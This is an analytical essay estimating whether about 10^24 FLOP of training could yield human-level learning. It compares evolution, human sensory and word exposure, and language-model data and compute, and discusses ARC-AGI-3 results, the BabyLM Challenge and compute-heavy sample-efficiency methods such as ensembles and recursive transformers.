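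Zador acknowledges, however, that humans spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. A spider that hunts from birth shows that a genome can specify hunting, but it is much weaker evidence about how a person comes to practise law. Human abilities may be more like animal abilities that combine inheritance and learning. Young rats form a map of their surroundings the first time they explore outside the nest, so the capacity to make maps is innate, but each map's content comes from experience. Human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth and then learn particular ones. Zador suggests that language works the same way. Unlike the head start in Shuvaev's experiments, this kind of inheritance makes learning quicker, but the animal studies don't measure how much computation it saves. Experiments that remove familiar cues from video games come closer to measuring its effect.

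Patel also cites people born blind or deaf, who he says have the same general intelligence as everyone else, though he refers to no study. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* makes a weaker claim, that their fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) "often remains normal" even though they do much worse on language tasks. This generalisation groups together people with very different access to language, including deaf people who sign fluently.

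If the claim is broadly right, human intelligence doesn't require a full stream of sights and sounds. Either the remaining senses supply enough to learn from, or inherited structure makes up the difference, and we can't tell which from the evidence. If anything, the less experience people need, the more inheritance could contribute. Sensory loss also gives no reason to lower the lifetime figure, because Carlsmith's estimate depends on how often neurons fire, not on how much information reaches them.

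Reading and mathematics are better evidence for learning. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, or roughly 200 generations, and most people's ancestors were illiterate until the last few generations. Evolution could not have selected for a reading circuit, still less for algebra, yet most children learn to read within a few years of starting school. The same goes for driving, which Patel says a teenager picks up with about 20 hours of practice. He also argues that even if evolution explains why AI systems need so much data initially, it doesn't explain why they need so much for each later skill, when an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred different professors.

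These skills still depend on inheritance. Reading uses a visual system that evolved to recognise objects and a language system that evolved for speech, and people designed alphabets and notations that such brains could learn. A new driver has also had sixteen years of practice at moving around. The examples therefore don't show that a random network could learn as quickly, only that what people inherit is general enough to help with tasks no ancestor faced. This makes the inheritance more like a good learning method than a store of finished skills.

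Zador went further in 2019, arguing that only a machine with a brain-like structure could match human abilities. He quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called abstract thought a thin veneer over a billion years of evolved skill in perception and movement. Language models have since become good at many abstract tasks without first mastering perception and movement, which counts against the strong version of this view. But they trained on far more text than any person reads, so they don't show that evolution's contribution is easy to replace.

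### The cost of finding it again

The amount of computation evolution used is a poor estimate of how much researchers would need. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, describes how the animals in each generation of a species collectively carry out many billions of steps of learning, then die with what they learned. In humans, teaching and culture preserve some of this learning, which is a further input that neither the genome nor the count of one brain's computation includes. Evolution keeps only changes to the genome. If 10^41 FLOP of brain activity produced at most 6 × 10^9 bits of genome, evolution used more than 10^31 FLOP per bit. Most of that activity kept animals alive and had no role in searching for better brains.

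Researchers can search more directly than evolution does. In Shuvaev's experiment with handwritten digits, the large network trained for 500 rounds, each on a sixth of the images. This is about 83 passes through the data, compared with about 20 for ordinary training. Finding a compact genome therefore took only about four times as much practice on the task as learning it once, not counting the training of the small network. The method is fast because, unlike evolution, it calculates which way to adjust each connection instead of waiting for helpful mutations, and it puts what one generation learned directly into the next generation's genome. The researchers also began with a task and a learning method that already worked, and nobody has an equivalent starting point for human learning.

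The search can also target the rules of learning. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) evolves simple rules for how experience changes connections, and it criticises an earlier method for needing too much computation and being hard to scale. Searching for learning rules generally takes a lot of computation, since the only sure way to test a rule is to let something learn with it.

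Byrnes expects people to design the learning algorithm themselves, as they designed aeroplanes after studying birds. He argues that automated search works best for programs that take little compute to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as image classifiers, whereas a learning algorithm takes a lot of compute to run but rests on a few simple principles. Writing in the days of GPT-3, he could say that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm, though later ones may come about differently. Marblestone's hypothesis poses a problem for this argument, because a large collection of special-purpose loss functions would be complicated enough to need automated search, yet each trial might require a long period of learning.

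The number of trials matters most here. A thousand complete lifetimes of learning would take 10^27 FLOP and a million would take 10^30, still only a hundred-billionth of Cotra's figure for evolution. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes guesses that one or two full-length runs and many smaller studies might be enough, as he believes they were for GPT-3.

Judging by small animals, the smaller studies could require little compute. Zador sees no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse's lacks. A mouse has roughly a thousandth as many neurons as a person and matures in about two months. If its brain's computation is proportional to its neuron count, the brain performs about 5 × 10^18 FLOP in that time, which one V100 processor could perform in 14 hours. Researchers could run a great many failed experiments at that scale, although a mouse-sized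 test would miss anything that matters only for language or long-term planning.

Developers can also get a good starting point from people. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in an October 2025 remark that Simon Willison quotes, says that AI companies are training systems to imitate what humans have put on the internet, not running evolution. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, a commentary on the same conversation, he agrees that DNA contains learning algorithms in remarkably compressed form, but says that building animals isn't the goal. Imitation replaces some of evolution's work with computation during training. Building the first system requires that computation, but later systems can start from a copy of the result.

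Once researchers have a specification that takes the place of the genome, they can likewise copy it with almost no compute, so the search for it adds to the compute needed for discovery but not to that of every training run. Unpacking the specification also adds little compute. Even if a program read all 0.75 gigabytes of it for each of the brain's 10^14 connections, at two FLOP per byte, it would use about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 15% of the lifetime figure.

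When evolution is taken into account, the human example supports the narrower claim that 10^24 FLOP of learning is enough for a system that starts with the right specification. That specification needs at most about 0.75 gigabytes beyond what a cell and a womb provide. Until researchers find such a specification, they have to compensate with extra computation each time they train a system from scratch. We can't estimate from the genome's size how long the search will take, because a short program can be very hard to find.

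## Present AI systems compared with human learners

AI systems need more data and computation than a person does, and the data gap is far larger than the computation gap. One would expect both gaps, because developers train these systems without the specification a newborn inherits.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, from June 2026, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million by adulthood. Developers train leading language models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, the words and parts of words into which a program splits text. He calls the difference "close to a million fold", but that fits only the upper part of his range:

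10 trillion tokens ÷ 200 million words = 50,000

100 trillion tokens ÷ 200 million words = 500,000

A rule of thumb gives the computation:

Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, a network uses about two FLOP per parameter to make its prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. Some networks use only part of themselves on any one token, and then only the active parameters count. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model whose parameters anyone can download, uses all 405 billion of them every time, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

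6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 36 human lifetimes of computation. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, from 2025, activates 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters, so training it on 36 trillion tokens took about five lifetimes. Companies seldom publish such numbers for closed models, but Patel estimates that leading models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. The last row of the table is based on his figures and the assumption that between a tenth and all of the parameters are active.

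| Learner | Words or tokens | Training computation | Computation per word or token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2 × 10^8 | 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^15 FLOP |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 10^12 FLOP |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 1.5 × 10^13 | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (2025) | 3.6 × 10^13 | 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^11 FLOP |
| Leading closed model, on Patel's figures | 10^13 to 10^14 | 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP | 3 × 10^12 to 3 × 10^13 FLOP |

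The human row counts computation up to age 32 but words only up to adulthood. Stopping both counts at 18 would lower the last figure to about 3 × 10^15 FLOP, which is not an important difference.

Llama was trained on 75,000 times as many words as a person encounters but used only 36 times as much computation, because the brain does about 2,000 times more computation per word. GPT-3 was trained on 1,500 times as many words and used less computation than a human lifetime. Human learning is therefore much stronger evidence that a learner can manage with little data than that it can manage with little computation.

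The data gap is also more certain than the compute gap, since it doesn't depend on how fast the brain computes. At the top of Carlsmith's range for the brain's speed, a lifetime of brain computation comes to 10^26 FLOP, and Llama's training used about a third of that. At the bottom of the range, Llama's training used as much compute as 3,600 lifetimes.

Neither gap compares learners of equal ability. Llama has more knowledge of law, medicine and foreign languages than any one person, but in 2024 it couldn't do most people's jobs. The rule of thumb covers only the training on text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. Patel describes this as turning computation into data, because a program checks the attempts and keeps the good ones for the model to imitate. A student might do a textbook problem once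 or twice, whereas one common method has the model attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times. The computation for those attempts would add to the totals in the table.

### Experience other than words

Children also see, touch and hear much that isn't language. Patel estimates that, counting all the senses, a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. If the figure is 100 billion, a training set of 10 to 100 trillion tokens is only 100 to 1,000 times as large. The brain's computation per token also drops to 10^13 FLOP, which is within the range for closed models. The data gap and the computation gap are then similar in size, so they differ greatly only when language alone is counted.

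If we count bits, the child can even come out ahead. The AI researcher Yann LeCun multiplied two million optic nerve fibres by ten bytes a second and 16,000 waking hours. By his estimate, a four-year-old has received more than 50 times as much data as a language model gets from its training text. The LessWrong essay that sets out to dissolve the sample-efficiency gap corrects several of his numbers. Measurements on guinea pigs suggest about ten bits a second for each fibre, not ten bytes, and the two eyes see much the same scene, so the second adds perhaps a fifth:

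10^6 fibres × 10 bits/s × 1.2 = 1.2 × 10^7 bits/s

1.2 × 10^7 bits/s × 2 × 10^8 waking seconds = 2.4 × 10^15 bits by age 12

At about four bits per token, a collection of 40 trillion tokens holds 1.6 × 10^14 bits of information, one-fifteenth of what the child has received.

This doesn't show that the child has had fifteen times as much to learn from, because a room looks much the same from one minute to the next. The essay acknowledges that its estimate doesn't remove this longer-term repetition. The estimate also leaves out the images that developers use to train leading models, as Byrnes pointed out in a reply. Blind people receive almost none of these bits and still learn. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words, but this argument is weaker because signs are words too.

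The data gap might therefore be a factor of 500,000, a factor of 100, or nothing, depending on the unit. Word count is the most useful unit for comparing how people and machines learn language, but it excludes what a child learns by other means, such as what a dog looks like before she learns the word.

### The case that the gap is mostly an artefact

The same LessWrong essay argues that most of the data gap comes from unfair comparisons and from choices that developers could change. Its central point is that a person who learns something quickly already has priors from years of experience and an inherited brain, whereas the network in the comparison usually starts with random weights. Once a language model has good representations, it can often learn a new notation from one example, or use unfamiliar software correctly after reading the manual once.

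Size may also explain part of the gap. According to the essay, a human brain has about 150 trillion synapses, while one of the largest models has perhaps 10 trillion parameters. Larger networks generally need less data to reach the same error, but Patel disputes how much of the gap larger models could close.

The essay's main algorithmic explanation is that the brain probably uses model-based reinforcement learning, which means building an internal model of how the world responds to one's actions and then practising inside that model. Someone who has fallen off a bicycle once can imagine many ways of falling off and learn from them without getting hurt. Companies train language models mostly on real text and real attempts at tasks. The models acquire some implicit knowledge of how the world works, but the training procedure can't easily use it to generate practice. According to the essay,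 inherited rewards such as curiosity play a smaller role, and the brain probably doesn't have a much better rule for adjusting connections than the ones engineers already use.

Developers have also had little reason to use less data, because text has been abundant. Two experiments described in the essay suggest that they could. Lee and colleagues first trained a language model on 160 million tokens of changing grid patterns, each produced by a different hidden rule. The model then learned from ordinary material 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast, which saved both data and computation. Yang and colleagues trained a program to write new documents related to those already in a collection. With a fixed supply of text, this gave up to about 60% of the improvement expected from twenty times as much original text. But finding related documents, training the program and generating the new text took considerable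 computation.

The essay predicts that most of the remaining gains in sample efficiency will be like the second case, with developers spending more computation on each real example. It concludes that human-level AI will probably need more training compute than leading systems use today. It argues against Byrnes's guess that one consumer gaming processor would be enough to train human-level AI from scratch, calling this too low by a factor of at least a thousand. It also rejects the view that human-level AI is far off because deep learning lacks some major ingredient.

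Byrnes replied that practice inside a learner's head still counts. The game-playing program AlphaZero trained on some 40 million games against itself. Even if later work showed that it needed only 100 games with a real board to learn the rules and could have imagined the rest, he argued, the 40 million would still be an important fact about how it learns. He thought people can't do anything comparable, because someone replaying a memory has mostly stopped attending to the world. Another commenter suggested that the brain might run such simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time, but Byrnes found that implausible.

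The 10^24 argument doesn't depend on which of them is right. Carlsmith's figure is meant to cover everything the brain computes, including any imagined practice. If the brain makes up for limited experience with extra computation, that computation is already counted in the 10^24 FLOP. Byrnes made a similar point about his own forecast, which rests mainly on estimates of the brain's computation and secondarily on sample efficiency.

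The essay's forecast of rising compute therefore needs another reason why machines would have to use more compute than brains do. The brain's rate could be well above 10^15 FLOP/s, or its inherited specification could save computation that developers would have to supply. The remaining possibility is that engineers haven't found a method as good as the brain's. The essay acknowledges this in its discussion, where it expects the missing methods to need more compute but adds that this expectation might reflect a lack of imagination about the alternatives.

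### Driving and controlling robots

Driving is a popular example because the raw numbers differ so much. A teenager practises for about 20 hours, while companies that build self-driving cars collect data from millions or billions of miles. Patel says that even if we include the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience, the teenager needs at least three to four orders of magnitude less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed.

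We can check that claim roughly against the mileages in the LessWrong essay, which are about 200 million for Waymo's driverless cars and 10 billion for Tesla's customers using its supervised system. At an average of 30 miles an hour:

| Learner | Hours | Compared with 16 waking years |
|---|---|---|
| Teenager, practice only | 20 | 0.0002 times |
| Teenager, all waking life | 90,000 | 1 |
| Waymo, road miles | 7 million | About 75 times |
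| Tesla, road miles | 330 million | About 3,700 times |

Tesla's mileage supports Patel's estimate, but Waymo's road mileage gives a difference of less than two orders of magnitude. Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, and counting those would bring its total close to Tesla's. However, the companies don't necessarily train on every mile their cars drive, and a mile of empty motorway adds little useful training data.

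A self-driving car is also limited by its onboard computer. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each, which is several thousand times fewer than the brain has synapses. The essay argues that a network this small needs more data to compensate for its size. Some of the driving gap may therefore be due to the car's limited computer rather than a poor learning algorithm.

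Byrnes agreed that comparing a teenager's practice with Waymo's data is unfair and proposed a fairer test, in which a general learning algorithm would get the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, then practise in a real car for 30 hours. He said no existing algorithm would learn to drive this way, because if one would, companies would already be using it. The essay's author agreed that some ideas are missing but gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing model-based system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Neither claim has been tested at that scale.

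Robotics shows a similar gap, though the evidence is changing quickly. Patel observes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, whereas millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't produced robots that handle complex, open-ended work. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports a more recent result, which suggests that robot-specific data may matter less than this implies. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for the previous version. Anthropic says the model did better than most AI systems built to control robots, and that its skill extends to tasks it never explicitly trained on. These are the company's own claims about a simulation, but they are what one would expect if broad training gives a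 machine some of the background knowledge that a teenager brings to learning to drive.

### Learning one more skill

Patel objects that a trained model still needs too much data for each later skill. He bases this on how developers teach those skills. Companies hire hundreds of experts per skill to write sample solutions, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. He found job listings for specialists who convert old documents into polished Word files, and for lawyers who write realistic securities filings. If a person needed that much help, learning to format a document would take decades of courses and millions of exercises.

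The example shows what companies choose to spend, which may be more than a model needs. A company that will run a model billions of times can afford to hire many experts to remove its last few errors, even if the first dozen taught it most of the skill. Patel cites no study that compares how much additional data a trained model and an educated person need to learn the same skill.

His argument also concerns only learning that changes a model's parameters. In what researchers call in-context learning, the parameters stay fixed, but examples and instructions in the model's current input change how it responds. A model that reads a manual and then uses the software has learned in this way, but it loses the knowledge when the session ends unless someone saves its notes or trains it further. A person who reads the same manual still remembers some of it a month later. Within a single session, however,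 models' sample efficiency now compares much better with people's than it used to.

### Learning within a task

The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of general intelligence, measures this kind of learning with the unfamiliar games described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. The designers excluded words, numbers and cultural symbols, so players can rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the test only if at least two completed every level.

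The score for each level depends on how many actions the system takes compared with a typical person who finished the level:

Level score = (human actions ÷ system's actions)²

If a person needs 10 actions to finish a level and the system needs 20, the system scores 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. Using fewer actions than the person earns only a small bonus, later levels count for more, and a level the system never finishes scores zero. Trying every possible move therefore scores poorly. To do well, the system has to work out the rules from few observations, so the test measures sample efficiency in a new setting.

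In March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September OpenAI's newest model had reached 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. The harness is the software that presents the game to the model and controls what it remembers between moves. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* reported the first perfect score.

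| Date | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 0.5% |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Not stated | 100% |

Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories to fit in its context window. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that these two features tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points above its best result under the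 Standard harness.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large gain for one generation of models. ARC Prize prefers that harness for comparing companies because it gives every model the same simple interface. The adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, since a person doesn't forget her reasoning after every move. Poor memory probably explains much of what had looked like slow learning.

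In the adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The human figures come from roughly 500 people whom the foundation did not select for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize found that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. It had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even when the systems won.

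These scores don't measure the computation used in training. The count of actions starts when a trained model begins a new game, so models trained with 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP would score the same if they made the same moves. The count also leaves out the computation a model uses to think between moves. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for a set of 55 games, or roughly $340 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus a bonus for each game they finished, and it estimates that the electricity to power a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Prices are a poor guide to FLOP, but they show that a player can make few moves and still use a lot of computation.

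A model may also learn quickly during the test because it practised on similar problems during training. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful solutions, and can repeat this millions of times. The foundation believes that models had practised on problems like those in its two earlier tests, whether or not the companies intended it. In one check, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the earlier puzzles' number code for colours, although the prompt didn't mention it. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones, which makes such practice harder but not impossible.

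The games are also much simpler than most human work, with fixed rules and a definite end. ARC Prize says that GPT-6.2 Astra's result doesn't make it a general intelligence. TecStudio reports that Astra's users complained of repeated steps and odd interruptions on long tasks, and that the model scored no higher than its predecessor on an index of coding ability.

Within those limits, the results are evidence that existing methods can produce a learner as sample-efficient as a person. They also support the LessWrong essay's claim that quick learning depends largely on what a learner already knows. But these models acquired their knowledge through enormous training runs, and a training method as efficient as human learning would have to produce a quick learner using about 10^24 FLOP.

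## Experiments with human-sized amounts of experience

The models that learn new games quickly first trained on thousands of times more text than a person hears or reads. Researchers have also given machines about as much experience as a person gets and measured what the machines learn. Most of these machines start from random parameters. The experiments test sample efficiency directly, and some of the published descriptions are detailed enough to estimate the computation as well.

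### Language from 100 million words

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, limits how much text a language model may learn from. The limit is 100 million words in the Strict track, roughly what a 12-year-old has heard, and 10 million in the Strict-Small track. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes the text collection that the organisers supply. It has about 28 million words of conversation with children, 25 million from children's stories, 22 million from film subtitles and 15 million from a simplified Wikipedia. The rest is mostly other dialogue. Entrants may use different text.

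Since 2025, models have been allowed only about ten passes through their training text. Choshen and colleagues set this limit because they consider hundreds of repetitions unrealistic for a child and want groups with few computers to be able to compete. They don't limit computation itself, partly because they think entries probably use less of it than a child's brain does.

We can check this for GPT-BERT, which won in 2024 and served in 2025 as a baseline, a reference model for entrants to beat. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that the Strict version had about 120 million parameters and trained for 12,330 steps on 131,072 tokens each:

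12,330 × 131,072 ≈ 1.6 × 10^9 tokens

6 × 1.2 × 10^8 × 1.6 × 10^9 ≈ 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP

At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs as much computation in 20 minutes as GPT-BERT used in training. By the age of 12 it has performed about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, more than 300,000 times as much. Even at the bottom of Carlsmith's range, it would have performed 3,000 times as much. GPT-BERT therefore learned from about as many words as a child does, but with a tiny fraction of the computation.

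The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model scores a point when it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing earns 50%. Individual people choose the correct sentence in about 89% of pairs. According to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), the best English score on the competition's leaderboard in early May 2026 was 80.75%. In 2025, some entries did about as well on this test as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

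Scores for knowledge of the world are much lower. EWoK tests common sense about physical and social situations, also by comparing probabilities. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports the highest score in the Strict track at the time of writing, 59.54%, which is less than ten points above guessing. Charpentier and colleagues found that the 2025 entries also fell short of people on language-understanding tasks, even after additional training on each task. They also describe another study in which models trained on 100 million words were far worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation.

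Models of this size also fail to develop robust in-context learning. The organisers had hoped to replace some of the extra training with written instructions and examples, but found that 100 million words were too few. Earlier research suggests that the mechanism behind this ability appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A child of 12 can learn the rules of a new card game from one explanation, so this failure matters more to the comparison with people than a few points on a grammar test.

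### What the winning entries changed

GPT-BERT won the 2024 BabyLM Challenge by training a model both to predict the next word from the words before it and to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. The model can therefore learn from each sentence in more than one way. The 2025 winners on language tasks also changed how the model trains, but their gains were small.

| Track in 2025 | Winner and its main change | Winner's average | Best baseline |
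|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, 100 million words | Simple Diffusion: restores text from which a varying share of the words is missing | 58.4 | 63.0 |
| Strict-Small, 10 million words | AMLM-Hard-Decay: hides the words that the model finds hardest to predict | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| Interaction, 100 million words | BLM: writes stories and learns from a larger model's marks | 54.4 | 54.1 |

The Strict winner scored lower than GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner. A Llama model graded the Interaction winner's stories for readability, coherence and creativity. Llama had trained on trillions of words, so the entry drew indirectly on far more than 100 million words. Even with that help, it scored well below the best Strict models.

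Many entrants tried to copy the order in which children learn by training models on short or simple sentences before harder ones. This was again the most popular approach in 2025, but it hasn't improved results consistently. Using the model's own errors to choose what it trains on, as AMLM-Hard-Decay does, has worked better.

In 2024, entries that used more computation tended to score higher. In 2025, after the organisers had limited the number of passes, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relation between computation and score in the Strict and Strict-Small tracks. Repeated passes may have been the main way to turn computation into better scores, but the entries also differed in many other ways, so the change could have other causes.

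Researchers disagree about how much the competition reveals about children. Wilcox and colleagues (2025), who helped organise it, concluded from the first year's entries that models can learn robust rules of language from a human-sized dataset, but not yet in a way that plausibly resembles human learning. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) points out that ten passes through the dataset give a model more exposure than a child, who hears each sentence once. The organisers had earlier defended repetition by arguing that people can keep learning from memories, but Bazin and colleagues say the organisers gave no evidence that children learn grammar this way.

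The training text is also often unlike what children hear. Speech to children made up only about a tenth of the 2024 winner's text, and the 2025 Strict-Small winner used none. Bazin and colleagues also cite the objection that comparing paired sentences is easier for models than judging one sentence without seeing the alternative, which people can do. In the studies they compared, models trained on realistic text generally scored below people on grammar, and such text helped in some cases but not others.

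Another measure compares the order in which models and children learn words. *Relational Attention* reports a weak negative correlation for the standard GPT-2 baseline, so the words that children learn earlier tended to be the ones it learned later. One of the new models showed no reliable correlation. A model can therefore acquire much of a language's grammar from as many words as a child encounters, while learning in a very different way.

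I think the results are good evidence that learning most of English grammar doesn't require trillions of words. They are much weaker evidence that existing methods could reach adult competence with a human-sized amount of text.

### Seeing while hearing

Text omits what a child sees when someone speaks. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong et al., 2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of his waking life in that period and included some 37,500 utterances, which were transcribed. The network learned to match each video frame with the words spoken at the time.

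In the main test, the network had to choose which of four pictures matched a word such as "ball". It was right about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, did only modestly better. With pictures of objects from outside the child's surroundings, the network's accuracy fell to about 35%.

The experiment shows that a general learning method can connect some words to objects from a small sample of one child's experience, without built-in knowledge of what words mean. But a two-year-old can recognise a ball in an unfamiliar house, ask for it and understand "not that one". Matching a word to one of four pictures tests only a small part of these abilities.

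Adding images has so far helped little in BabyLM. In 2024, no entry that combined text and images beat the organisers' baselines. The only such entry in 2025 averaged 49.0 on language tasks, below the baseline's 55.8. Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that the image data they supplied may have held entrants back, because it had already passed through a vision network that entrants couldn't train. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether sight helps children learn language.

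### More computation for the same text

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) tested how much models could learn from a fixed amount of text if computation were unlimited. It trained them on 200 million tokens of web pages, or about 150 million words, and measured how well each model predicted web text it hadn't seen.

The researchers first tried the two obvious ways to use more computation, repeated passes over the training text and larger models. Both improved predictions at first, then made them worse as the models began to overfit, learning peculiarities of that text that don't occur elsewhere. Even with the number of passes adjusted for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

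Kim and colleagues next tried stronger regularisation, which means methods that discourage overfitting. They used weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if fitting the data keeps increasing it. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount of weight decay. With this change, predictions improved with every increase in model size they tried, up to 1.4 billion parameters.

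They then trained ensembles, which are groups of models whose predictions are averaged. The models in an ensemble train on the same text, but in different orders and from different random starting parameters. One theory is that each model learns some useful patterns that the others miss. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Ensembles worked best when each model overfitted a little, with twice as many passes over the text and half as much weight decay as a model meant to be used alone.

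To express these gains as data efficiency, Kim and colleagues estimated how much more text the standard method would need for equally good predictions.

| Method | Best result from models they trained | Estimated limit with unlimited computation |
|---|---|---|
| One model with strong weight decay | 2.09 times | 2.29 times |
| Ensemble of such models | 3.75 times | 5.17 times |

The figure of 5.17 comes from two extrapolations, first to infinitely many members and then to infinitely large ones. The firmer figure is 3.75, from an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. If each member made 16 passes, as the researchers' rule for ensembles implies, the training computation was:

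6 × 1.4 × 10^9 parameters × 2 × 10^8 tokens × 16 passes × 5 models ≈ 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP

That is 80 times what one member would use to read the text once.

An ensemble also takes a lot of compute to run, because every member has to process every word. Kim and colleagues reduced this compute by distillation, in which a new model learns from the output of older ones. Eight models of 300 million parameters generated text together, and a new model of the same size trained on a mixture of that text and the original. It kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage and took an eighth of the compute to run. Training took more compute, because the eight older models had to be trained first. Distilling even a single model into a new one of the same size improved predictions, which surprised the researchers.

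They reported a larger multiplier, 17.5, when they gave an already trained Llama model further training in mathematics. An ensemble of eight copies, trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while the standard procedure reached 39.2% with 73 billion. But the standard procedure wasn't well tuned for small datasets. On 4 billion tokens it scored 30.6%, and changing one ordinary setting, so that the parameters were adjusted after smaller groups of examples, raised this to 34.5%, nearly 40% of the ensemble's improvement.

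Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a larger gain in training from scratch. The Slowrun is an open contest to predict web text as well as possible after training on 100 million tokens, with no limit on time or computation. Q Labs says that by March 2026, within a few weeks of the contest's start, an 18-billion-parameter ensemble performed as well as a standard model would after training on 1 billion tokens, making it ten times as data-efficient. One improvement came from training each model in the ensemble both to predict the text and to imitate the previous model, which lengthened the run from about ten and a half hours to sixteen.

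The figure is the organisers' own, and it can't be compared directly with Kim's because the two standard models differ. Contestants also choose methods by their results on the same held-out text, so some of the measured gain may not carry over to other text.

Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, found another way to use computation. An ordinary language model passes each word through a stack of layers, each with its own parameters, so adding layers adds both computation and room for memorisation. They instead use the same layer repeatedly, which adds computation but almost no parameters.

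When trained on 10 million words, the repeated-layer models' average score over three tests rose as the number of repetitions increased to 16, then fell slightly by 32. The best of them scored 46.2, compared with 45.1 for the best ordinary model. When trained on 100 million words, a repeated-layer model with 404 million parameters had a higher average than an ordinary one with 1.2 billion. The researchers wanted a way to use more computation when text is scarce, rather than to save computation.

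### What the extra computation buys

All of these methods improve sample efficiency by using more computation, but they start from so little that the increase need not rule out training a human-level system on 10^24 FLOP. The table compares their computation with a child's, using the central estimate of the brain's speed.

| Learner | Text | Training computation | Time for a brain to do as much |
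|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, Strict-Small | 10 million words | 3 × 10^16 FLOP | 30 seconds |
| GPT-BERT, Strict | 100 million words | 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP | 20 minutes |
| Kim and colleagues' best ensemble | 150 million words | 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP | A day and a half |
| Child to the age of 12 | 100 million words | 4 × 10^23 FLOP | 12 years |

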